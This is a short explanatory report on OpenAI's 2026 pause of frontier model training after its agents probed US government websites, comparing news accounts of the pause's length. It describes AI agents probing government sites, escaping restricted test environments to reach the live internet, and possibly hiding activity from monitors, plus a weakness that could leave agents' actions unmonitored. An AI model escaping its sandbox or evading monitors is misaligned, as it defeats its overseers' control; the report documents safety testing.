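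Condon (2026) reports in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* that the decision came hours after OpenAI disclosed separate incidents involving government websites. Those disclosures may have added to the pressure to pause, but OpenAI gives the 20 September incident as the reason in its report.

The length of the pause depends on when it began. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes OpenAI's figure of 11 days and its restart date of 1 October, which implies that the pause began on the day of the incident. Condon dates the decision to 25 September, which would mean the wider pause lasted about six days.

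OpenAI had said it would resume only after confirming that it had closed the gap and testing its defences further. It had teams of AI agents try to escape from their restricted environments. The agents found previously unknown weaknesses, some of which allowed them to reach the live internet, and OpenAI says it fixed these before restarting. It also says it found no route to the internet that agents could trivially exploit while hiding their activity from its monitors, though this doesn't prove that none exists.

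OpenAI set the conditions for restarting training and judged for itself whether it had met them. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that METR and Redwood Research had found several weaknesses during a pilot review earlier in the year, including one that could have left hundreds of agents' actions unmonitored. OpenAI told the two organisations it had patched every weakness that affected its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes.
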